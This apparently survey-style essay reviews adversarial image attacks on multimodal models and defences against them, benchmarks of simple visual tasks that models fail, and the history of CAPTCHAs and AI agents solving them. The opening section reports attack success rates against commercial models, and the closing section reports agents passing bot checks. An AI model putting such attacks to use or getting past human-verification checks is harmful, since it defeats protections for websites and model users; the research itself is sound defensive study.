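Attacks have improved quickly. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues published an attack and claimed in the paper's title that it succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 21.9% for the same attack on GPT-5.4, and Yuan and colleagues measured 23.4%. GPT-5.4 apparently resisted the attack much better than the older models, although the original test may have differed in other ways. Within about a year, a new attack had raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 to 67%.

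Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report even higher figures for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their best success rate was 93% when they sent the target model no pictures beforehand, and 97% when they could first study its replies.

All these rates depend on the definition of success. Two descriptions can reach the threshold rating of 0.5 if they share the main subject but differ in much else, and a stricter threshold would give lower rates. Averaged over all pairs, including the failures, the rating for Jia and colleagues' attack was 0.51 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.65 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The scoring can also miss errors that the attack didn't aim for. If a model describes an altered picture of a dog as a pile of blankets, it has misread the picture, but the attack counts as a failure because blankets weren't the target.

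The permitted changes are large enough to be visible in some pictures. Participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study made relatively few errors when classifying images with changes of this size, though a different attack produced those changes.

Ordinary image processing gave only limited protection. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average across six commercial models. Compressing the attacked pictures as JPEG files lowered this to 80.3%. The best of the six defences tested, a learned filter designed to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%. An attacker who knew about the filter could probably succeed more often.

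### More time to reason

A person who suspects a trick can look again and think about what doesn't fit. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether extra computation helps a reasoning model in a similar way. In the image part of the study, a version of o1 that accepts images had to name the object in each picture, with the possible classes listed in the prompt. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

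The attacked images came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 that other researchers had built in 2023 to fool Google's Bard, with perturbations of up to 16/255. More reasoning consistently improved the model's accuracy on them, but the effect was small. McDonald and colleagues reported that the attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered versions and on ImageNet-A, so some of the gain probably had little to do with resisting attacks. Nobody designed the images to fool o1, and Zaremba and colleagues left stronger image attacks to future work.

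Later tests found even less benefit from reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran their attack on three commercial models with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, the attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning starts, so any further reasoning is based on bad evidence.

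In an experiment by McDonald and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the class from the description alone. LLaVA described the photograph as a colourful abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. When a model with a more robust encoder described the same photograph as a black bird, possibly a duck, Claude chose the wrong bird after brief reasoning but the coot after longer reasoning.

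Having models reason over the image itself has not clearly solved the problem either. In one example from *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that could internally zoom in and highlight parts of a picture still failed to recover from a nearly invisible perturbation. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) reports that reasoning in steps tied to the image raised accuracy but also made models more sensitive to altered pictures.

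### Hardened encoders and their cost

If the encoder is the weak point, it can be given adversarial training. *Robust CLIP* (2024) trains CLIP's encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same vector as the original encoder gives the clean one. The method needs no labels and only about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP originally. The new encoder can then replace the old one in a multimodal model without changing the language model.

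Delta2-LLaVA, which took more compute to train, used adversarial training both when its encoder learned from web pictures and when the whole model learned to follow instructions. McDonald and colleagues compared it with ordinary LLaVA-1.5 and a version with the encoder that took less compute to train. In the first four columns, models chose among 30 labels for the Attack-Bard pictures, either directly or after describing the image. The last column gives accuracy on the photograph questions under attack at 4/255.

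| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning | Questions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| With the cheaper robust encoder | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 23.0% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 61.0% |

Hardening lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 8 points for direct answers and 10 to 11 points with reasoning, but Delta2-LLaVA then did as well on attacked pictures as on clean ones. A larger model did not make hardening unnecessary. On a more difficult version of the test with 1,000 labels, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 72 billion weights, scored 57% on clean pictures and 13% on attacked ones when it answered without reasoning.

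McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps most when the encoder is already robust. The table supports this only weakly, because it covers just 200 pictures and the difference is small: on attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 to 11 for the hardened models. A better test used one reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, with and without a hardened encoder. Thousands of words of reasoning per picture brought significant gains only with the hardened encoder. For an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened version's output mentioned the snout 28 times. The ordinary version's output mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and ended with the wrong answer.

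They also ran white-box attacks to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. At 16/255, ordinary LLaVA gave the attacker's answer after about 6 steps on average, while Delta2-LLaVA withstood all 100 steps in 12 tests. At 64/255, the attack succeeded on Delta2-LLaVA. In one case it succeeded only by making a football look like a cube, so a person might have given the same answer. One attack with 100 steps is a much weaker test than AutoAttack, so these results may overstate the model's robustness.

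### Two different claims about newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are harder to fool with transfer attacks. In Jia and colleagues' tests, both attacks were less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, and on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but more effective on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested a different task, judging whether an altered picture and an altered caption matched, and found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

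Even if these rates fell steadily, that would be weak evidence of robustness, because a company's new encoder may just be less similar to the open encoders that attackers use. The next attack may then remove the advantage, as happened with GPT-5.4.

Testing the second claim directly requires a model's weights. OpenAI has them for its own models, but its image tests used pictures built to fool Bard. Transfer results still give a minimum success rate for white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker could submit the same pictures. At 16/255, a white-box attack would succeed at least 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, by Jia and colleagues' measure. None of the leading models they tested in August 2026 would withstand such an attack.

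For closed models, the evidence at 4/255 is indirect. Ordinary LLaVA scores zero on questions about photographs at that budget, and a closed model whose encoder had no adversarial training would probably do about as badly. The companies don't disclose how their encoders work, so outsiders can't check.

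## 2024 to 2026: simple visual tasks that leading models fail

By 2024, multimodal models could describe photographs, read charts and answer college-level questions about diagrams, but they often failed questions a child could answer about clean pictures. Over the next two years, researchers published many tests of such simple tasks. Most showed a large gap between humans and models at first, but scores on some of the skills rose quickly.

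### Two tests from 2024

In April 2024 Xingyu Fu and colleagues released BLINK, a set of 3,807 multiple-choice questions based on 14 classic problems in computer vision. One task is to tell which of two points marked in a photograph is closer to the camera. Another is to find the point in a second photograph that matches a point marked on an object in the first. People scored 95.7%. The best model, GPT-4V, scored 51.3%, and random guessing would have scored 38.1%. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, people reached 93 and GPT-4V reached 21.

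*Vision language models are blind*, which Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published that July, used even simpler pictures. Its test, BlindTest, has seven tasks with lines, circles, squares and letters. Models had to say, for example, whether two circles overlap or how many times two coloured lines cross. Four leading models averaged less than 60%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about three-quarters right. The title is too strong, because the models did better when the shapes stood well apart than when they touched, overlapped or lay close together.

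Newer models do much better on questions of this kind. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other models with people, using questions from 55 benchmarks, including BLINK and BlindTest. They pooled the questions by skill, so they don't report separate scores for BLINK or BlindTest. On spatial reasoning in two dimensions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 and people scored 95.8. But on telling similar images apart, it scored 86.1 and people scored 96.5.

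### Puzzles from children's textbooks

Chen and colleagues published BabyVision in January 2026. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and picked about 100 sample images. They then searched the web for similar images and narrowed some 4,000 candidates down to 388 questions. The 22 types of task include finding an object's shadow, counting repeated patterns and following tangled lines from one end to the other. Two experts had to agree on each answer and on the reasoning behind it.

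Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model, scoring 49.7%, about 15 points ahead of the next. Adults scored 94.1%, though the gap between them and the models varied greatly from task to task.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Find the shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
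| Find the same one | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

A typical task type has fewer than 20 questions, so the figures for individual types are rough. Chen and colleagues found that models often lost track of a line where it crossed another.

People would normally solve such a puzzle by tracing the line with a finger or pencil, so Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image and video generators, which had to mark the answer on the picture. The generators were unreliable overall but showed some promise on the tracking and comparison tasks that were hardest for multimodal models. Some of the multimodal models' difficulty may therefore come from having to work in words.

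BabyVision's questions are also part of Rasheed and colleagues' survey, which pools them with questions from other tests. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 77% on every group of recognition and reasoning skills in the survey, but the pooled scores don't show how it did on BabyVision itself.

### Following a rope

Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision, released in July 2026, around tasks that people solve by looking back at a picture several times. Some require scanning the whole picture for scattered items, and others require following a path or comparing details that are far apart. A program draws each puzzle, and an image generator then redraws it as a realistic scene. For example, loops become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints.

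GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, solving 9 of the 85 puzzles (10.6%). It scored zero on 11 of the 17 task types. Claude Fable 5 solved three puzzles. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per puzzle.

One task is to list labelled points in the order a tangled rope passes them. Suppose the rope starts at S and passes eight other points. A model might describe the picture as "a tangled rope that starts at S in the lower left and passes points A, C, F, H, K, M, P and T." That description is accurate, but it would be equally accurate for any of the 8! = 40,320 orders in which the rope could pass the points.

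Adding each label's position doesn't determine the order either, because the rope may loop away from the nearest label and come back to it later. The order depends on where each strand goes after each crossing, which a short description leaves out. A person follows the rope from one crossing to the next, looking at each one to see which way the rope continues.

A long enough description of the image could contain the answer, for instance by giving coordinates for every bend. Zhang and colleagues used random curves with dozens of bends so that no concise description would be enough. They expect this to work less well as models get better at describing images.

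The errors suggest that the models weren't following the rope. Zhang and colleagues looked at 18 runs on three tasks that require listing items along a path. The models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and they never completed a path correctly. A model that followed the path but had a 10% chance of error at each step would still complete a six-step path correctly 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

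In counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the items as the number of items grew. When asked to find differences between two panels, they tended to answer that there were none. GPT-5.5 gave this answer on nearly every test item at its three highest reasoning settings, and missed all the real differences.

More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at maximum reasoning effort, while the cost per puzzle rose almost a hundredfold. The model also scored 2.4% when given the questions without the pictures.

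### Writing code to examine a picture

Zhang and colleagues also let models write and run their own image-analysis programs. This raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3.5% of the puzzles to 50.6%. GPT-5.5 solved 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%. The programs helped most with comparing shapes, where a model can crop two regions and measure them. Of the 25 path-following puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved one, Claude Opus 4.8 three and Claude Fable 5 ten. No model solved any puzzles about counting tangled loops.

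One puzzle illustrates what went wrong. It shows a network of beads joined by strands on a cobbled surface, and asks how many enclosed regions the network has. For a connected network, the answer is

regions = strands − beads + 1.

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the true answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5 used the right formula, but its colour filter confused beads and strands with the gaps between the cobblestones. It counted 67 strands and 56 beads, so it answered 12. The program also produced an annotated picture in which a person could have seen the mistakes, but checking it takes the same visual skill that the model lacked. In a maze puzzle, another agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting route.

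The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle and cost between $2.74 and $7.63. The scores without tools are better evidence of a model's visual ability, but a patient user could get results closer to the scores with tools.

Test setup can matter even more outside vision. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 abstract, game-like environments that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. One model has scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under one setup and 99.9% under another. The test mainly measures the ability to work out unknown rules, so neither score is much evidence about vision.

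### What a picture implies

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI and its partner Elorian released a test of what people infer from a scene. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe its 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. They removed questions that could be answered from a close-up of the right spot, so the test depends less on seeing fine detail than ActiveVision does.

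Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives several examples. In one, models see a photograph of a library shelf and have to say whether two more white books would fit. They would, in the gaps between the books. In another, models see a photograph of a striped flag and have to say which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is towards the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got both questions wrong on all three tries.

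Twenty people scored 93.1% overall, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. It scored 6.6% when it was given only the questions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 55.4%. Both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points, so the two performed about equally well.

Guo and colleagues classified the causes of 8,573 wrong answers on a test of intuition. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. Another 41% involved something the picture only implied, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Only 5% came from faulty logic after the model had got the facts right.

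Coding agents improved the results here too. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3%. Across the four agents tested, repeated inspection cut failures due to missed visual clues from 154 to 110. It barely affected a common mistake about depth, in which a model treats two things as lined up in space because they overlap in the picture. Those errors only fell from 102 to 101, since zooming in on a flat image doesn't add any information about depth.

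### The same model at 83% and 28% on counting

HumanSightBench, which Su and colleagues released in November 2026, has 2,876 questions about clean images. GPT-6 Astra again did best, with 65.6% on the pass@3 measure, which requires only one correct answer in three tries. It solved 84.0% of the line-tracing questions but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Qwen 3.8 Max came second overall with 63.9%.

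In one question, a speech bubble in a comic contains the made-up word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. They apparently gave a word that would be likely in such a bubble instead of the one printed there. Another picture contains 106 rings of exactly the same colour among many others. GPT-6 Astra counted 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. The annotators who checked that people could answer the questions were allowed to zoom in. Anyone can answer a question like the one about the rings, but it takes patience.

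Rasheed and colleagues' survey, published in September 2026, reports much better results for the same model. The table's last column shows the highest score among the other five models.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Spatial reasoning, 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.1 |
| Spatial reasoning, 3D and several views | 89.6 | 94.1 | 77.2 |
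| Visual logic | 81.1 | 87.0 | 67.5 |
| Telling similar images apart | 86.1 | 96.5 | 77.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | 80.3 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 72.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting in the survey but 27.5% on HumanSightBench. On reading text, it scored 98.1 in the survey but 58.0% on HumanSightBench, which includes stylised lettering, less common languages and questions about where text appears. The model can clearly count and read in many ordinary cases, so results like these depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

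The survey's 22-point gap on recognition is less certain than it looks in the table. Rasheed and colleagues took the human scores from the original tests when those reported them, so people and models may not have answered the same mix of questions. The human score of 98.9 for recognition probably comes from V*, the test of small details on which Kang and colleagues' participants, who couldn't zoom in, scored far lower.

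### Questions chosen because models failed them

Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered, which lowers the score of any model that resembles the ones used for screening. The filtering behind ImageNet-A has the same effect. Several other tests also used models' errors to choose or adjust their questions.

In October 2025, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues asked each student in a graduate course on AI for five questions that seemed easy for people but that a leading chatbot had got wrong. They kept 235 questions for *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), about 43 of which ask for a written answer about an image.

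Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule for *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test. They gave five models four tries at each candidate question and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The task also had to be simple to explain and solvable by people without expertise, and a model's failure had to seem absurd.

| Test (2026) | Best score at release | How model errors affected the choice of questions |
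|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 49.7% | No such filter stated |
| ActiveVision | 10.6% | No such filter stated, but the tasks are meant to defeat a single look |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, image questions | 66.9% | Students submitted questions that chatbots had failed |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 53.6% | No such filter stated |
| HumanSightBench | 65.6% (pass@3) | Researchers removed questions that models had mastered |
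| Humanity's First Exam | 98% | At least one of five models had to make a mistake |

How much a filter lowers the scores depends on whether the models repeat their errors. Suppose five models each answer every question correctly 97% of the time and err at random. In four tries each, they would make at least one mistake on 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, of the questions. If the filter kept only those questions, each model would still score about 97% when it retook them. But if a model always fails the same questions, keeping only those lowers its score to 0%, as happened to ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

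This helps explain how Humanity's First Exam could select questions that models had failed and still produce scores near 98%. HumanSightBench is closer to the second case. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed 461 of its questions on all three tries.

How questions are selected can also raise the human score. For Humanity's Sixth Sense, three rounds of reviewers had to agree on the answer to each question, and only 522 of 3,466 candidates were kept. This makes sense for a test of what people find obvious, but it leaves out scenes people disagree about, so the human score of 93.1% doesn't measure how well people interpret scenes in general.

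Choosing questions because models failed them can't explain the whole gap, since BabyVision, ActiveVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense found large gaps and don't report filtering questions that way. But their designers did look for types of task that would be hard for models.

Researchers can also set the level of a score directly. In *MarrBench*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adjusted their computer-generated tasks until one model, Kimi K3, scored roughly 25 to 65 points out of 100 in trial runs. The best of ten models, Gemini 4 Argon, later scored 65.2. Because the tasks were tuned this way, that score means little by itself, and comparisons within the test are more useful. Models had to look at a picture and write a program that drew the requested result, such as the outline of each object. The program itself had no access to the picture. All ten models earned 14 to 36 more points for getting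 the content roughly right than for getting the exact pixels right. An ordinary person would also struggle to draw exact outlines by writing coordinates, so the gap reflects a limit on precision more than a failure at an easy task.

### How quickly the scores rose

Some of these gaps have narrowed within months. On a furniture-assembly test from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from 28% to about 80% in less than a year. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes a similar pattern in AI tests generally, in which models take only months to master tests that were supposed to last for years.

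Humanity's Sixth Sense allows a cleaner comparison, because Guo and colleagues ran older and newer models on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. All five models came out in 2026. The researchers wrote the questions for the test, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, although some of the pictures were already on the web.

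HumanSightBench shows how uneven the improvement is. The table gives pass@3 scores for the same two OpenAI models.

| Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Line tracing | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Contour recognition | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Visual reasoning | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

If the screening used GPT-5.6 Sol or a similar model, that model's scores would be artificially low and the improvement would look too large. Even so, line tracing improved far more than counting did. Earlier models had done especially badly on line tasks in BabyVision and ActiveVision. Zhang and colleagues' ActiveVision results don't include GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the improvement extends to that benchmark's ropes and mazes. Zhang and colleagues' program can generate new puzzles, which would make a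 good test.

Blind-Spots-Bench gives a rougher indication of progress. Students could submit a question after seeing a chatbot available in October 2025 fail it just once. By mid-2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9% of the image questions correctly. Some of that improvement may be luck, since a chatbot that failed a question once might have got it right on another try. No model got more than 60% of the counting questions right.

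Extra reasoning explains only part of the improvement. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra generally did better with more reasoning, but its accuracy on questions about past events dropped by 14 points when Guo and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from high to the next level. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools helped GPT-6 Astra with counting, where it could point to each object and then count the points. Tools added at most 20% to the cost in the tests they compared, while the highest reasoning settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest.

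### Getting an easy question right every time

Average accuracy on the easiest questions is now too high to separate the best models clearly, so Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently models succeed. Their test, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions in families of four closely related variants. Some questions are text-only. One picture question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

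The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and in every family they could produce correct answers within four tries. When all four variants had to be right every time, their average fell to 85.8%, and individual models scored from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between success within four tries and success every time.

Four tries at each of four variants make 16 answers per family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. When a model gets a question wrong, asking again will therefore often produce the same mistake.

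Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This agrees with the ActiveVision results, where the models had plenty of time to reason but began by misreading the picture.

Models also differ in consistency on harder images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific pictures, with tools for inspecting the images. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. Some models that solved a similar number at least once were much less consistent. The questions require scientific knowledge, so they don't measure a gap on tasks that are easy for people.

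It is less clear how far the best models fall short of people on Humanity's First Exam. A person who gets 1% of easy questions wrong, at random, would answer all 16 questions correctly in about 85% of the families (0.99¹⁶), which is almost exactly the average of the top five models. People miscount mugs and misread signs, especially when bored or in a hurry. A fair comparison would give people the same 16 questions per family, spread out so that they couldn't remember their earlier answers. Kelly and colleagues aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much lower standard than 99%.

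## CAPTCHAs and the attempt to keep a visual task hard, 2000 to 2026

For more than two decades, websites have used CAPTCHAs, automated tests meant to let people through and stop programs. Most of these tests have relied on some difference between human and machine vision, and they are the longest practical trial of whether anyone can count on such a difference. When models catch up with people on a visual benchmark, researchers can write a harder one, but a website whose CAPTCHA no longer works may also let in the programs it was trying to stop.

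### The reasoning of 2003

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote one too. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test against such programs, which asked people to read slightly distorted letters before they could register a web page. A Carnegie Mellon group introduced the idea of a CAPTCHA in 2000, and Yahoo used one of the group's designs to protect its free email accounts.

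*CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, set out the formal theory in 2003. Under its definition, at least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must also provide a way to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. With α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, for example, at least 95% of people would each pass more than nine times out of ten, and a program that passed more than one time in ten would be an advance in AI.

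The approach comes from cryptography, where some encryption is secure as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A CAPTCHA would be secure as long as no program could, for example, read distorted words as well as people do. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation" because either the test works and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and thereby solves a useful problem.

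They also required that a program generate both the puzzles and their answers, and that its code be public, with only its random choices hidden. A test that relied on a secret collection of pictures would not qualify, because an attacker who got the collection could pass without any progress in AI.

Cryptographers can respond to faster factoring by using larger numbers, but an AI problem has no equivalent size to increase. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed repetition as a substitute. If people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program solves it 10% of the time, a website that sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers will admit people 99.1% of the time and the program 0.9%. This assumes that the program's errors are independent. If the program always solves one of ten puzzle types and never solves the others, and each visitor gets five puzzles of one randomly chosen type,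 it still gets through 10% of the time.

They did not expect any particular test to last. They wrote that many AI researchers believed all such problems would eventually be solved. But a sign-up form needs protection only during sign-up, so a website could switch to a new problem whenever someone solved the old one.

### Distorted text

In the first widely used CAPTCHA, people typed a word whose letters were bent or partly hidden. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik soon wrote a program that read Yahoo's version with more than 80% accuracy. *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reported success rates of up to 60% against Microsoft's Hotmail. Such rates are too high for security because a program can easily make many attempts.

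In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues described a system that showed people scanned words from old books that text-recognition software had failed to read. People's answers helped to digitise the books. Each answer also correctly labelled an image that machines could not read, which is the kind of example needed to train better text-recognition software.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. In 2014 it announced that its software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. This was Google's own figure, published when the company was replacing distorted text with something else, but independent attacks also suggested that software could read such text.

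### Grids of photographs

In the replacement, people often had to click every square in a grid that contained, for instance, a traffic light. A 2016 attack solved 70.78% of Google's image challenges, according to *Robot Visions* (2026). In 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer reported solving 100% of the image challenges in reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the grids.

*Robot Visions* reports passing 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions. This is lower than the 2024 figure, but the researchers used only free models that run on an ordinary computer, without further training. The best accuracy on single challenges was 58% for one type and 43.5% for another. Sessions presumably allow more than one try, and a program that is right 58% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent tries about 93% of the time.

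People find CAPTCHAs harder than designers hoped. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had people solve several types then in use and compared their performance with published results for programs that solve them. The programs were 85% to 100% accurate, mostly above 96%, while people were 50% to 85% accurate. The programs were also faster on every type except image grids, where both took about 18 seconds. People took 22 seconds when the grid appeared during a more natural task.

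The human scores for distorted text are probably too low. Searles and colleagues measured accuracy by how much participants agreed with one another, and they counted wrong capitalization as an error to get the range of 50% to 84%. A 2010 study found that people read eBay's distorted text with 93% accuracy. Most of the programs scored higher than even that, so by 2023 reading distorted text was no longer a task that people could do and machines couldn't.

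The second half of the win-win argument has held up only in part. Mori and Malik's work advanced text recognition. But the image grids were broken largely by networks that researchers had built for other purposes, so breaking them seems to have been more a by-product of progress in AI than a cause of it.

### Puzzles for web agents

Vendors next tried puzzles that take several steps, such as rotating an object until it faces the right way, to defeat programs that could only recognise things. By 2025 multimodal models could also work as web agents, which look at a page and then click, drag or type. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types, and people still did far better.

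That lead did not last long. Several of the same researchers reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one older type, in which the solver must find a particular animal. Leading models solved 80% to 90% of the puzzles of a harder type called Bingo, which requires swapping two squares to complete a row. The team then designed 27 new types, with tasks such as folding boxes, judging shadows and completing animated jigsaws.

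Three other tests from 2026 take different approaches. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fairly conventional types of puzzle, some of them also in harder versions, and in one condition checks the record of clicks and drags as well as the answer. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses words, objects and human figures made of dots that stand out from other dots only when they move. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype built from pictures in which scattered or disguised parts form a hidden whole.

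| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | 98.8% or 85.2% | 5.9% |
| *HLL*, clean pages | no score | 90.0% |
| *HLL*, harder versions | no score | 62.0% |
| *HLL*, clicks and drags also checked | no score | 45.0% |
| *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* | 99.6% | 16.8% |
| *GestaltBench*, prototype | 66.1% | 20.8% (average of three) |

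The two human scores for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* come from different groups. People with a background in computing solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in about 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background solved 85.2%, and their individual scores ranged from 66.7%, for a person in their eighties, to 92.6%. A website that used these puzzles would reject roughly one in seven attempts by people like them.

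The model scores partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of 20 trial puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. But the types were also hard for models that were not used in the filtering. GPT-5.2 solved 8 of 135 puzzles (5.9%), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.0%. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, or about $390 per solved puzzle.

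Some of these failures have little to do with sight. The agents saw pages as still screenshots, although ten of the 27 types use animated images. In one jigsaw, an agent looked at the right area and then pressed "submit" without dragging any pieces. Written hints about each type raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score only from 3.2% to 6.4%. But on a type that requires timed clicks on red dots, they raised its score from 15% to 100%, so the model must already have been able to see the dots.

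The same caution applies to the moving dots. The best agent did no better than guessing among the six possible answers, but it too worked from screenshots, and a system that takes in continuous video might do much better. Firestone wants researchers to remove this kind of constraint before they compare how people and machines see. Zhang and colleagues write that they want to measure a gap in current agents, "not to claim permanent machine incapability".

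In *HLL*, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean pages, averaging 90% across ten CAPTCHA types. Five of those types had harder versions, on which its average fell from about 98% to 62%. When the test also checked the record of clicks and drags, Claude's average on eight types fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 45.0%. That check measures whether an agent uses a mouse in the expected way, so it reveals little about vision. Without a human score, it is unclear how many people the check would reject.

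People failed about a third of their attempts at the *GestaltBench* prototype, which required them to choose exactly the right set of pictures. Setting several puzzles could widen the gap between people and programs, as von Ahn's group proposed. Given the scores in the table, and assuming independent errors, a website that set eleven puzzles and required at least five correct answers would admit about 96% of people and 6% of program attempts. But few visitors would put up with eleven puzzles, and the scores are rough because the prototype had only 16 challenges.

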